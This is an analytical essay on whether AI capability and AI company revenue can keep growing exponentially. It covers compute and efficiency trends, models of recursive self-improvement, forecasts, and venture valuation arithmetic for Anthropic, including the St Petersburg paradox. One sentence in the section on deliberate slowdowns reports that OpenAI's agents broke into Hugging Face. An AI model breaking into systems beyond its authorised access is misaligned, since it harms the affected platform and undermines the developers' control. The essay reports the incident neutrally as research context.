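Other measures differ even more. The price of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level Epoch AI picked. That price also reflects cheaper chips and the seller's profit margin. By Epoch's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026 while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so better use of the chips accounts for a gain of only about 1.8-fold. None of these measures is quite what a forecaster needs. Some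 improvements save a lot of compute at one scale and very little at the next, so the rate sustained over ten years could be well below the rate in any single year.

It's also unclear whether methods would keep improving if compute slowed. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, and experiments use chips.

### What a compute slowdown would do to time horizons

Whitfill and colleagues built a model around this dependence. It has two parts:

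time horizon growth = e × (training compute growth + efficiency growth)

efficiency growth = c × growth in compute for experiments

Growth here means the rate at which the logarithm increases, and e and c are constants. The estimate for e is about 0.45, so doubling training compute lengthens the time horizon by 37% if the methods stay the same. If compute for training and for experiments grow at the same rate, everything on the right side of the equation is proportional to that rate, so halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

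To test the first part, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The methods within each family were nearly the same, so the differences came mostly from compute. On a log-log plot, the horizon rose roughly in a straight line with compute over about four orders of magnitude, although it flattened somewhat at the top.

They then used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under that projection, models would reach a 50% time horizon of one month in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they would reach the same milestone seven years later than on the original trend. Milestones further along the trend are delayed more because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. If the flattening in their test is real, the delays are longer still, and models would reach week-long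 tasks at 50% reliability seven years late instead of two.

The forecast started from METR's seven-month doubling time, but time horizons have since doubled about every four months. If they keep doubling every 131 days from the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, they would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027. That is before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins, so the four-year delay for that milestone would disappear. At 80% reliability, Opus 4.6's horizon was only 70 minutes, and the same pace would lead to month-long tasks in the autumn of 2028. Delays would then mostly affect longer tasks and higher reliability.

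The faster doubling also fits the model poorly. If time horizons grow strictly in proportion to compute, the growth rate of compute should have risen by more than half since 2024. Epoch's figures show no such jump in training compute, although companies disclose too little to rule one out. Reasoning models are a likelier explanation, but the model does not account for new methods that arrive all at once. It also assumes that chips, never researchers, limit progress on methods, which rules out AI systems speeding up research on a fixed stock of chips. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of compute still cut the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

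### Ord's case for a slowdown from 2027

Toby Ord, the philosopher who wrote on Lindy's law, expects a slowdown for a different reason. In a series of essays, he argues that most of the recent gains in reasoning came from letting models use far more compute on each answer. A company has to pay for this extra compute every time someone uses the model, whereas it pays for training only once. *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* summarises another of his arguments, that the dollar cost of the tasks AI agents can do may be rising even faster than the length of those tasks.

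The other source of gains was reinforcement learning. It started out so small that, by Ord's estimate in October 2025, companies had scaled it up about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once it accounts for half of that cost, another millionfold increase would multiply the total by about a million.

In February 2026 Ord estimated in the same thread that reinforcement learning could grow another tenfold before it matched the compute used in pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from text. He thought companies could afford roughly one more tenfold increase after that. Because of this remaining room and the new data centres about to open, he predicted "a bit of slowdown" in 2026 but "appreciable slowing" only from 2027. The prediction for 2027, his main one, is still untested. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons have shown no slowdown in 2026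 so far, but Ord warned that time horizons might keep rising simply because companies were spending more on each attempt.

Epoch AI replied that the cost of running models falls too quickly for this to matter so much. According to gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a blog summary of the reply, the cost of a given capability drops five- to tenfold a year because newer models need fewer words to reach an answer and newer chips are cheaper to run.

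At this rate, a task that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year, which is a good reason to doubt that long tasks will stay too expensive to use. Falling costs give less reason to expect new records at the recent pace. If each doubling of the time horizon needed ten times as much compute per task, a tenfold fall in cost each year would allow only one doubling a year at the same cost per task, while the recent trend has been nearly three.

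Another reply, *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, describes what would happen if investment in AI stopped growing as a share of the economy. Each year, efficiency would still triple and chips would improve 1.4-fold, so effective compute would grow tenfold every 1.6 years.

If spending stayed flat, effective compute would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of 15-fold, using Epoch's figure for chips. That is a little over half the present number of doublings per year, so a four-month doubling time for horizons would become about seven months. If Whitfill and colleagues are right that methods improve only as fast as compute allows, progress would drop to a quarter of its present pace, and the doubling time would be about 16 months. Growth would still be exponential in both cases, but a forecast based on the last two years would be much too high.

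### The optimists' record

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that people underestimate AI because they evolved to think in straight lines. In *The compute explosion is the technological story of our time* (*MIT Technology Review*, 2026), he cites growth from about 10¹⁴ operations for the systems of 2010 to more than 10²⁶ for today's largest models. He calls this a growth in training data, but the figures are for compute. A trillionfold increase in 16 years is about 5.6-fold a year, and the trend began long before the language models that most people associate with it.

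The record is impressive, and those who bet against it were wrong. But training runs in 2010 cost so little that companies could multiply their budgets many times and still spend little, as they later did with reinforcement learning. They can't do that once budgets reach hundreds of billions of dollars. Suleyman says the explosion is only beginning, but another trillionfold increase would need hundreds of times the world's present energy production, even on the most efficient conventional chips that Ho and colleagues thought possible.

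The optimists have a stronger case on data. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch predicted that developers would probably run out of high-quality text before 2026. Two years later they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well and train on the same text several times. Developers have since turned to text written by other models and to reinforcement learning, which needs far less human writing. *AI in 2030* says the remaining problem can be overcome.

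The early forecast counted one kind of data and assumed that developers would keep using it in the same way. Forecasts of power or chip shortages can fail for the same reason, since a shortage gives people a strong motive to find a substitute. But reinforcement learning helps less with work that only people can judge, so a lack of data could still hold back progress there.

### Slowing down on purpose

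Developers can also choose to hold back the inputs, and in 2026 some did. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models and said it would resume only once it trusted its new safeguards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry and governments to coordinate the speed of development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. President Trump said that the United States would not slow down. The pauses probably had little effect on growth, because two weeks is only about a tenth of the recent doubling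 time and idle chips can be used again afterwards. An agreement to slow the growth of compute would matter much more, because compute would fall further below the old trend every year.

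## Whether AI doing AI research could keep the trend going

If the supply of chips slows, AI progress will depend more on better methods, and until recently human researchers found nearly all of those. If AI systems could do the research themselves, the number of researchers a company can hire would no longer limit it. Each generation of systems would also help produce a better one, which would do more research. This loop, known as recursive self-improvement, is the strongest reason to think that AI capability could grow exponentially for a long time, or even faster than exponentially. The main obstacle is that discoveries get harder as a field advances.

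### Each doubling takes more researchers

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the progress of various industries, products and firms with the number of researchers behind it. Chipmakers needed more than 18 times as many researchers to keep chip density doubling every two years as they had in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), which covered an earlier draft, reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year, a rate that halves it every ten years. Bloom and his colleagues found similar declines almost everywhere they looked, and concluded that exponential growth had continued only because research effort grew fast enough to offset them.

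Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that the decline is hardly surprising. Chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s, so each new doubling started from a level up to 32 million times higher. The decline also looks milder per doubling, because an 18-fold increase in researchers over 25 doublings means that each doubling took only about 12% more researchers than the one before. If the number of researchers had doubled every time chip density did, chipmakers would have had far more than they needed, and progress would have sped up.

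More efficient AI software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, whereas denser chips don't multiply the number of chip designers. Progress in AI can therefore accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) also points out.

### Why steady growth would be a coincidence

The standard model of this process goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors:

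growth rate of A = k × R^λ / A^β

Here A is the level of technology, in this case the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and k is a constant. The return to effort, λ, is usually below 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort makes progress only 52% faster. The parameter β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.25, each doubling of A makes progress 16% slower for the same effort.

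While people do the research, A can grow exponentially as long as companies keep increasing R exponentially. But suppose AI does all the research, and R rises in proportion to A because better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. In each case in the table, the first doubling takes four months.

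| | λ − β = +0.2 | λ = β | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5th doubling | 2.3 months | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10th doubling | 1.1 months | 4 months | 14 months |
| 20th doubling | 9 days | 4 months | 4.6 years |
| Time for all 20 | 2.4 years | 6.7 years | 34 years |

At +0.2, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into about 31 months. This is hyperbolic growth, and some limit must slow it before then. At −0.2, progress never stops, but A eventually grows only as the fifth power of time, which any exponential eventually overtakes.

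Steady exponential growth requires λ and β to be exactly equal, which economists call a knife-edge case, and nothing in the model guarantees this. The exponential record of the past few years doesn't show that they are equal, because companies were adding people and chips the whole time. Automated research is therefore a poor argument for endless growth at today's doubling time, though it could support a long period of roughly exponential growth. If λ exceeded β by only 0.02, the tenth doubling would still take 88% as long as the first, and AI measurements are too rough to detect such a small change.

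### Is the return to research high enough?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, tried to estimate which side of the threshold AI would fall on. They imagined a company that had replaced every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, and assumed that its supply of chips then stayed fixed. Research also needs chips for experiments, so more thinking alone has less effect than the simple model implies. They therefore multiplied λ by a factor α, with a central value of 0.5.

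Progress then accelerates only if λα is greater than β. They call the ratio λα/β r, which is also the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. To estimate r, they started with a figure for image-recognition software and adjusted it for the differences from their scenario.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image-recognition software, from Epoch AI's data | 1.4 |
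| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments no longer grows | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to design methods for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 | 1.2 |

Only the first row is close to a direct measurement, and it comes from a different kind of AI. The adjustments depend heavily on judgement, and a final figure one-fifth lower would put r below 1. Davidson and Houlden give a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6 and about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

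Their central estimate is also much closer than the examples in the table to the point where doublings stop getting faster. With λ at 0.6 and α at 0.5, an r of 1.2 means that λα exceeds β by 0.05, so each doubling takes 97% as long as the last. They assume that software efficiency has a ceiling, between a million and 10¹⁶ times its level when AI takes over the research, and that r falls steadily to zero on the way there. Starting from 1.2, r drops below 1 after a sixth of that distance, measured in doublings, and the acceleration ends.

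Davidson and Houlden expect software progress to become between two and 32 times faster as soon as AI takes over the research. Largely because of this jump, they give about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. But it shows that progress could transform the technology within a year even if it didn't stay exponential.

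### How much research depends on experiments

The result depends heavily on whether extra thinking can replace experiments. If AI researchers need fewer or smaller experiments, a fixed stock of chips need not slow them much. But if every new idea needs a large test, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) examines how much compute OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought per employee between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries. If compute is a good substitute for researchers, companies should respond to this change by buying far more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures this response. If it is above 1, software could improve explosively on a fixed stock of chips, provided ideas don't get harder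 to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted raw compute, which means that researchers and chips can easily replace each other. But the largest models grew, so an experiment on a nearly full-sized model took more compute. When they instead counted how many of these experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers can't replace experiments at all.

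The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, one for each company and year, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute. If that share changed much over the decade, both estimates could be wrong.

Software progress could also speed up a lot despite a chip shortage. According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, one common formula for inputs that can't easily replace each other implies that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times faster. A commenter on the LessWrong copy doubts that compute and research labour are so hard to substitute for each other. Compute for AI experiments has varied by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and human research labour by only three or four. If research needed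 the two in nearly fixed proportions, one of them should have been almost useless at the start or the end of that period.

Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, are less optimistic. A summary on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that when they gave compute two-thirds of the weight in research, the effective return fell about threefold, to below 1. They propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would be a much better test than reanalyzing old company accounts.

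In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson considers it a crux whether [discoveries on small models work on large ones]. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of methods that help more as training runs get larger. Much of the rest may come from better data. If so, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips couldn't repeat the past decade's progress just by having more ideas. But Epoch AI also thinks that earlier studies underestimated how fast software was improving, and that correcting this makes an explosion more likely.

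### How strong the loop is today

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to measure the loop as it works now, while people still do much of the research. They ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing. For that, the product of three quantities has to exceed 1:

- **Return to research:** how much software efficiency improves, in percentage terms, for each 1% of extra research effort. They use a value of 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled every year.
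- **Capability from efficiency:** how far better software raises capability. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **Research from capability:** how much one more point on the index increases research effort. Hardly any direct evidence exists for this.

The first two values imply that the loop sustains itself if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's staff estimated in 2026 that AI made them four times as productive. Even if all of that gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only 9%. To reach 15% a point, AI would have had to make them about 11 times as productive.

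Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. They estimate that it has a little over half the necessary strength. Even at that level, it adds to growth from other sources, since every 1% gain in efficiency would eventually lead to a further 1.3%.

The comparison with the threshold could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean 2% to 4% a point. But the authors also list an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using it in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which would make the loop strong enough already. An average since early 2025 could also hide a recent rise. In METR's *Economics of recursive self-improvement*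 (2026), two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that crossed the threshold might not stay above it. AI may speed up only some parts of the work, and the rest would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses half of a chip's capacity, for example, better code can at most double its speed. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare AI agents to robots that help pick apples, and note that many observers think the agents have so far picked only the low-hanging fruit.

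The acceleration could also be confined to tasks that a computer can check, such as programming and mathematics. Cunningham and his colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than an acceleration in everything. METR's time horizon might then rise rapidly while the economy changed much more slowly.

### What the companies report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reported that Claude wrote 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. Each engineer was adding about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Its 2025 models did better half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026.

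OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's AI use cost almost nothing in February and about $600 a day by late August. At that rate, 250 working days would cost about $150,000. Willison guesses that the steep rise from late July began when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

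All these figures are self-reported, and most measure how much AI the companies use, not how much faster they make progress. An engineer can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. As AI takes over more of the work, the parts people still do also increasingly limit the overall speed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by assuming that research tasks can't easily replace one another. If AI did 80% of all research work instantly and people did the remaining 20% at their old speed, research would be only five times as fast.

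Measured progress has sped up much less than the amount of code has grown. METR estimates that Anthropic's capabilities index has risen nearly twice as fast since October 2025, and some of that speedup may come from extra chips. The slow growth Ramez Naam found in OpenAI's real research tasks came just as the company's researchers were using far more AI. The record is too short to rule out a delayed effect, but it shows no sign of explosive growth.

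### What forecasters expect

In August 2025, METR published a pilot survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The median expert gave a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

The capabilities index rises roughly in line with the logarithm of effective compute, so tripling the growth rate of effective compute should make the index rise about three times as fast. METR's later estimate for Anthropic is lower, a nearly twofold acceleration within 15 months of the survey. But it covers only one company, and the forecast period has more than two years left. That much acceleration so soon makes the superforecasters' 8% look rather low.

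In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028. Even if AI research were fully automated, by the reasoning of Cunningham and his colleagues, progress would not accelerate if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough or chips ran short.

The best-known forecast of a rapid explosion is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors at the AI Futures Project published in 2025. In their scenario, recursive self-improvement produces superintelligence in 2027. They expected AI to go from outperforming the best programmers to far outperforming the best AI researchers in eight months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives roughly a 20% chance of progress faster than that. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that an explosion driven by software alone would last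 beyond a tenfold gain in efficiency.

None of these forecasts has reached its deadline. So far, people can check only forecasts of the ordinary trend, and several were too cautious. For example, METR's original seven-month doubling time proved too long. But a faster exponential and a self-sustaining acceleration can look the same for a year or two, so that error doesn't show that the forecasts of an explosion are right.

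## How much growth venture investors need

Critics who accuse AI companies of exaggerating their growth often add that the companies' investors need that growth to continue for years. Venture investors do need a lot of growth, for reasons unrelated to AI. How much they need, and for how long, depends mainly on the price they paid and how many of their other investments fail.

### How a venture fund earns its return

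A venture-capital firm raises a fund from outside backers, such as pension funds and universities, and pays them when it sells the fund's shares in young companies, either on the stock market or to another company. According to *How do venture capitalists make decisions?* (Gompers, Gornall and colleagues, 2019), a fund typically lasts ten years, with three years of automatic extensions. A company that will take 30 years to become valuable is therefore of little use to such a fund.

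Most venture-backed start-ups lose money for their investors. Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2014), in *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, used a commercial database to follow every American start-up that received its first early-stage venture funding between 1985 and 2009. For each one, they divided the value at the investors' exit by the total amount invested. About 55% lost money. Only 6% returned more than five times the investment, but that 6% produced about half of all the money returned.

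The database had no sale price for many acquired companies, and it listed some inactive companies as still operating. Kerr and colleagues assumed that a sale without a reported price had returned 1.5 times the investment, and that a company with no new funding for three years had returned a quarter of it. Both guesses are probably too generous, since most of the unreported sales seem to have been fire sales. Other assumptions gave much the same pattern.

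Levine (2014), in *Venture Outcomes are Even More Skewed Than You Think*, rejects a rule of thumb among venture investors that a third of companies fail, a third return the money invested and a third do well. The figures from Kerr and colleagues also suggest the rule is too optimistic.

A few very large gains have to make up for all these losses. The firms that Gompers and colleagues surveyed told their backers to expect 3.5 times their money, on average. Suppose a fund makes ten equal investments, of which six return nothing and three double. To reach 3.5 times overall, even before fees, the tenth has to return 29 times its cost. The venture firm Sequoia did even better with Google. It invested $12.5 million in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth more than $4 billion, which is more than 320 times as much.

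Investors would not need so many attempts if they could recognise the next Google. Kerr and colleagues obtained the scores that partners at one large, successful venture firm had given to companies when they first invested. The correlation between the scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, and the biggest winners had scored no differently from the failures. (The partners may still have been good at rejecting hopeless companies, because the data cover only those they funded.)

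Venture firms limit their losses by investing in stages. In an example from Kerr and colleagues, a project costs $110 and has a 1% chance of being worth $10,000, so it loses $10 on average. A test has a one-in-ten chance of a good result, which would raise the project's chance of success to 10%. After a good result, the project would be worth $890 more than its cost on average, so the test is worth running if it costs less than a tenth of that, or $89. Venture firms similarly put a small sum into each of many unlikely companies and add more money only to those that do well.

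### The returns investors ask for

Gompers and colleagues surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms. Among firms that set a required yearly return, the average was 31%, and it was 29% for those that specialise in late-stage (older, larger) companies. Firms that set a required multiple of their money wanted 5.5 times on average, and the late-stage specialists wanted 3.2 times. These answers are roughly consistent. Money takes a little over six years to grow 5.5-fold at 31% a year, and about four and a half years to grow 3.2-fold at 29%.

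Actual returns are lower than 31% a year. Gompers and colleagues suggest that some early-stage investors calculate the required return assuming the company succeeds, which leaves out the failures. They also cite research in which the average venture fund at least matched the S&P 500 share index for most starting years since 2004, a much lower standard than 31% a year. Their sample over-represented graduates of three leading business schools and probably better-than-average firms.

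Few of these investors forecast growth over a whole decade. A fifth of the firms did not forecast a company's cash flows. The most common forecast period was three to four years, and only 3% of firms looked seven or more years ahead. When setting a price, 86% considered how they expected to sell their shares. Over 90% of the investors thought that "unicorns", private companies valued at more than $1 billion, were overvalued, and those who had invested in one were just as likely to say so.

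A venture investor can therefore buy shares without believing in ten years of growth, as long as somebody else will later pay more for them. The critics' account is too simple, because the investor needs some growth before the sale and then a buyer who expects more growth.

### Why funds pass over steady businesses

Paul Graham's *Startup = Growth* (2012) defines a startup as a company designed to grow fast. Graham co-founded Y Combinator, a programme that funds and advises new companies. A barbershop isn't a startup by his definition, however well it is run, because it can only serve people who live nearby, while a search engine can serve almost everyone.

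Y Combinator considered growth of 5% to 7% a week good. A company that earns $1,000 a month will earn $7,900 a month after four years if it grows by 1% a week, and $25 million a month if it grows by 5% a week. Graham thinks people who dismiss startups judge them by the median startup, which is usually a failure, while investors care about the average. For example, a company with a 5% chance of growing a hundredfold has a higher average return than one that is certain to double, even though the first will probably fail.

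An investor could instead take a share of a steady company's profits every year. Graham objects that the owners of a private company can easily hide its profits, for instance by overpaying a supplier they also own. An investor who waits to sell the shares has less need to check the accounts, because the founders can't get rich without making the investors rich too. In AVC's *Growth* (2012), the venture investor Fred Wilson agrees with Graham about growth and says his firm looks for it too, but calls it "traction".

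Kerr and colleagues compared companies that had received venture money between 1986 and 1997 with other new companies of the same industry, age and initial size. By 2007, 75% of the venture-backed companies had closed, compared with 66% of the others. But the surviving venture-backed companies employed 3.6 times as many people as their whole group had at the start, while the other survivors employed two-thirds as many as their own group had. Investors had chosen companies they expected to grow, so this doesn't show that venture money caused the growth. But it does show that investors accepted a somewhat higher risk of failure for the chance of building a much larger company.

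None of this requires permanent growth. Graham describes a slow start while the founders work out what to sell, then a period of rapid growth, then a slowdown as the company reaches its own limits and those of its market. He says these phases form an S-curve, and the length and slope of the steep part determine how big the company gets. If the company in his example kept growing by 5% a week, its revenue would go from $25 million a month to the size of today's world economy in about five more years.

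Even the steep part may not be exponential. The business blog A Smart Bear uses figures from the software company HubSpot and the ride-hailing company Lyft to argue that fast-growing companies grow quadratically, adding more each year while their percentage growth falls. Two companies are a very small sample, but an investor could make a good return from either kind of growth.

### What Anthropic's price requires

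In May 2026 Anthropic raised $65 billion at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, which includes the new money. Anthropic (2026) announced that its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, had passed $47 billion that month. Investors therefore valued the company at about 20 times its run rate.

Suppose one of them wants a return of 25% a year for seven years, which is slightly less than late-stage investors asked for in the survey:

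- At 25% a year, money grows 4.77-fold in seven years. Anthropic would have to be worth about $4.6 trillion in 2033.
- If buyers then pay ten times revenue, half the multiple of 2026, its revenue has to be about $460 billion.
- Growing from $47 billion to $460 billion in seven years takes about 39% a year.

This ignores dilution. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. If new shares cut the May investors' stake by a fifth, Anthropic would have to be worth $5.75 trillion for them to earn the same return.

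The table changes only the required return and keeps the seven years and the multiple of ten.

| Required return a year | Value needed in 2033 | Revenue needed in 2033 | Revenue growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.9 trillion | $188 billion | 22% |
| 15% | $2.6 trillion | $257 billion | 27% |
| 25% | $4.6 trillion | $460 billion | 39% |
| 29% | $5.7 trillion | $574 billion | 43% |

A required return of 10% or 15% may be more realistic for some buyers, because many were not venture funds. They included Singapore's state investors GIC and Temasek, the fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and the memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix. Another $15 billion of the round came from earlier commitments by large cloud companies, including $5 billion from Amazon. Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider, so it can profit from Anthropic's growth even if the shares return little.

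Venture funds have traditionally avoided companies that need as much capital as Anthropic does. Kerr and colleagues report that the funds invested heavily in biofuel and solar technology for a short time, found that the plants took too much money and time, and largely withdrew.

Earlier investors need much less growth. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic's valuation was $380 billion in February. An investor who bought at that price would earn 25% a year if the company were worth $1.8 trillion seven years later, which is less than twice its value in May.

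The revenue growth also doesn't have to be exponential. Revenue would reach $460 billion if it doubled in the first year and then grew by 70%, 50%, 30%, 20%, 12% and 10%. But the company would then be growing by 10% a year in 2033, and buyers might not pay ten times its revenue.

### The price of growth that never ends

In theory, a share is worth all the cash its owners will ever receive from it. Investors count later payments for less, because they have to wait for the money and might never get it. The yearly reduction is called the discount rate, r. If the payments grow at a constant rate g forever, and g is lower than r, their total value is:

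value = next year's cash flow / (r − g)

Chew (2022), in *St Petersburg Paradox*, quotes the investor Benjamin Graham's example of how strongly the result depends on growth. Graham used a discount rate of 7%, which gives these values:

| Yearly growth, forever | Value as a multiple of next year's payment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 14 |
| 3% | 25 |
| 5% | 50 |
| 6% | 100 |
| 6.5% | 200 |
| 7% or more | infinite |

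At a discount rate of 7%, a share that pays any dividend would have infinite value if the dividend grew by 7% or more a year forever. Nobody pays an infinite price, so investors must expect growth to fall below the discount rate eventually. The formula does allow slower growth to last forever. At a discount rate of 25%, that could mean growth of 20% a year, but the size of the economy rules this out. If Anthropic's revenue grew by 20% a year from $47 billion, it would overtake world output in about 59 years, even if output grew by 5% a year in money terms. At 39% a year, that would take about 28 years.

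The formula also shows how much growth the multiple of ten implies. Suppose Anthropic paid its shareholders $115 billion in 2034, a quarter of the previous year's revenue. A value of $4.6 trillion would be 40 times that payment. At a 10% discount rate, the formula gives 40 only if the payments grow by 7.5% a year forever. They would eventually exceed the output of any economy that grew more slowly. If buyers expected the payments to grow by 4% a year, they would pay only $1.9 trillion, and the May 2026 investors would have earned about 10% a year despite seven years of 39% annual revenue growth.

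Buyers could still justify a price of $4.6 trillion without assuming fast growth forever. The payments would have to grow by 20% a year for a little over seven years after 2034, and by 4% a year after that. An investor who wants 25% a year therefore needs seven years of very fast growth, and then buyers who expect about seven more.

### Peter, Inc.

David Durand examined this problem in "Growth Stocks and the Petersburg Paradox", which the *Journal of Finance* published in September 1957. The paradox comes from a game that the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli presented in St Petersburg in 1738. Peter tosses a coin until it lands heads. He pays Paul one ducat if that happens on the first toss, two if on the second, four if on the third, and so on. With each toss, the payment doubles and the chance of receiving it halves, so each possible toss adds half a ducat to Paul's average winnings. The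 number of tosses has no limit, so the average is infinite, yet almost nobody would pay more than a small sum to play.

Durand imagined that Peter instead founded a company, Peter, Inc., and sold Paul shares with a growing dividend. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto (2014) set out the connection in *The St. Petersburg Paradox and Capital Asset Pricing*. Each time the coin lands tails, Paul receives a dividend that is larger than the last by the growth rate g, and the payments stop at the first heads. If the chance of heads is r/(1 + r), Paul's average winnings exactly equal the value given by the formula. Discounting at 10% a year is therefore like assuming a one-in-eleven chance each year that the dividends stop for good. When g is at least as high as r, the payments grow at least as fast as the chance of receiving them shrinks, and the average becomes infinite.

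The reasons for not paying a fortune to play the game apply to the shares too. First, Peter couldn't make the largest payments. If the first payment is one dollar, after 35 tails he owes more than all the gold in Fort Knox was worth in the 1950s, and after three more he owes about as much as the American national debt at the time. Second, extra money matters less to someone who already has a lot. The mathematician Gabriel Cramer calculated that if the usefulness of money grows only with its square root, the game is worth about 2.9 ducats. Third, a prudent player with limited savings would risk only a small part of them, because the most likely result is a small payment.

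Durand also argued on economic grounds that a company can't grow forever at or above the discount rate. It would have to invest ever larger sums at above-ordinary returns, but according to economic theory, returns on new investment fall to the ordinary level in the long run. He concluded that a growth company can invest only a limited amount at unusually high returns, and that the main task in valuing it is to estimate how long it can keep doing so.

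J. B. Williams, an earlier writer on valuation, dealt with the problem by assuming that dividends follow a logistic curve, which gives the shares a finite value however fast the early growth is. Critics who tell AI investors that growth follows a sigmoid are repeating an old assumption from finance. Eisdorfer and Giaccotto also get a finite value, by assuming that growth drifts back towards a long-run average. The long-run rate has to stay below a limit, but the model does not limit short-run growth.

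Durand doubted that anyone would find a reliable way to value growth companies, because two centuries of work had not produced an agreed solution to the coin game. Benjamin Graham (1957) quoted this conclusion in a footnote two months later. Székely and Richards returned to Durand's article in *The St. Petersburg paradox and the crash of high-tech stocks in 2000*, after investors had pushed technology shares to unprecedented prices in the late 1990s and then suffered heavy losses.

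### Growth in profits and growth in capability

Investors in companies like Anthropic thus need profits that grow for a long but finite time. This requirement differs from exponential growth in AI capability and is in one way easier to meet. Revenue growing 39% a year doubles roughly every two years, or a little over three times in seven years. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every 131 days, it would double almost 20 times in the same period. Capability could therefore grow far more slowly than it has recently and investors could still earn their 25% return, for example if many businesses were only starting to use existing models.

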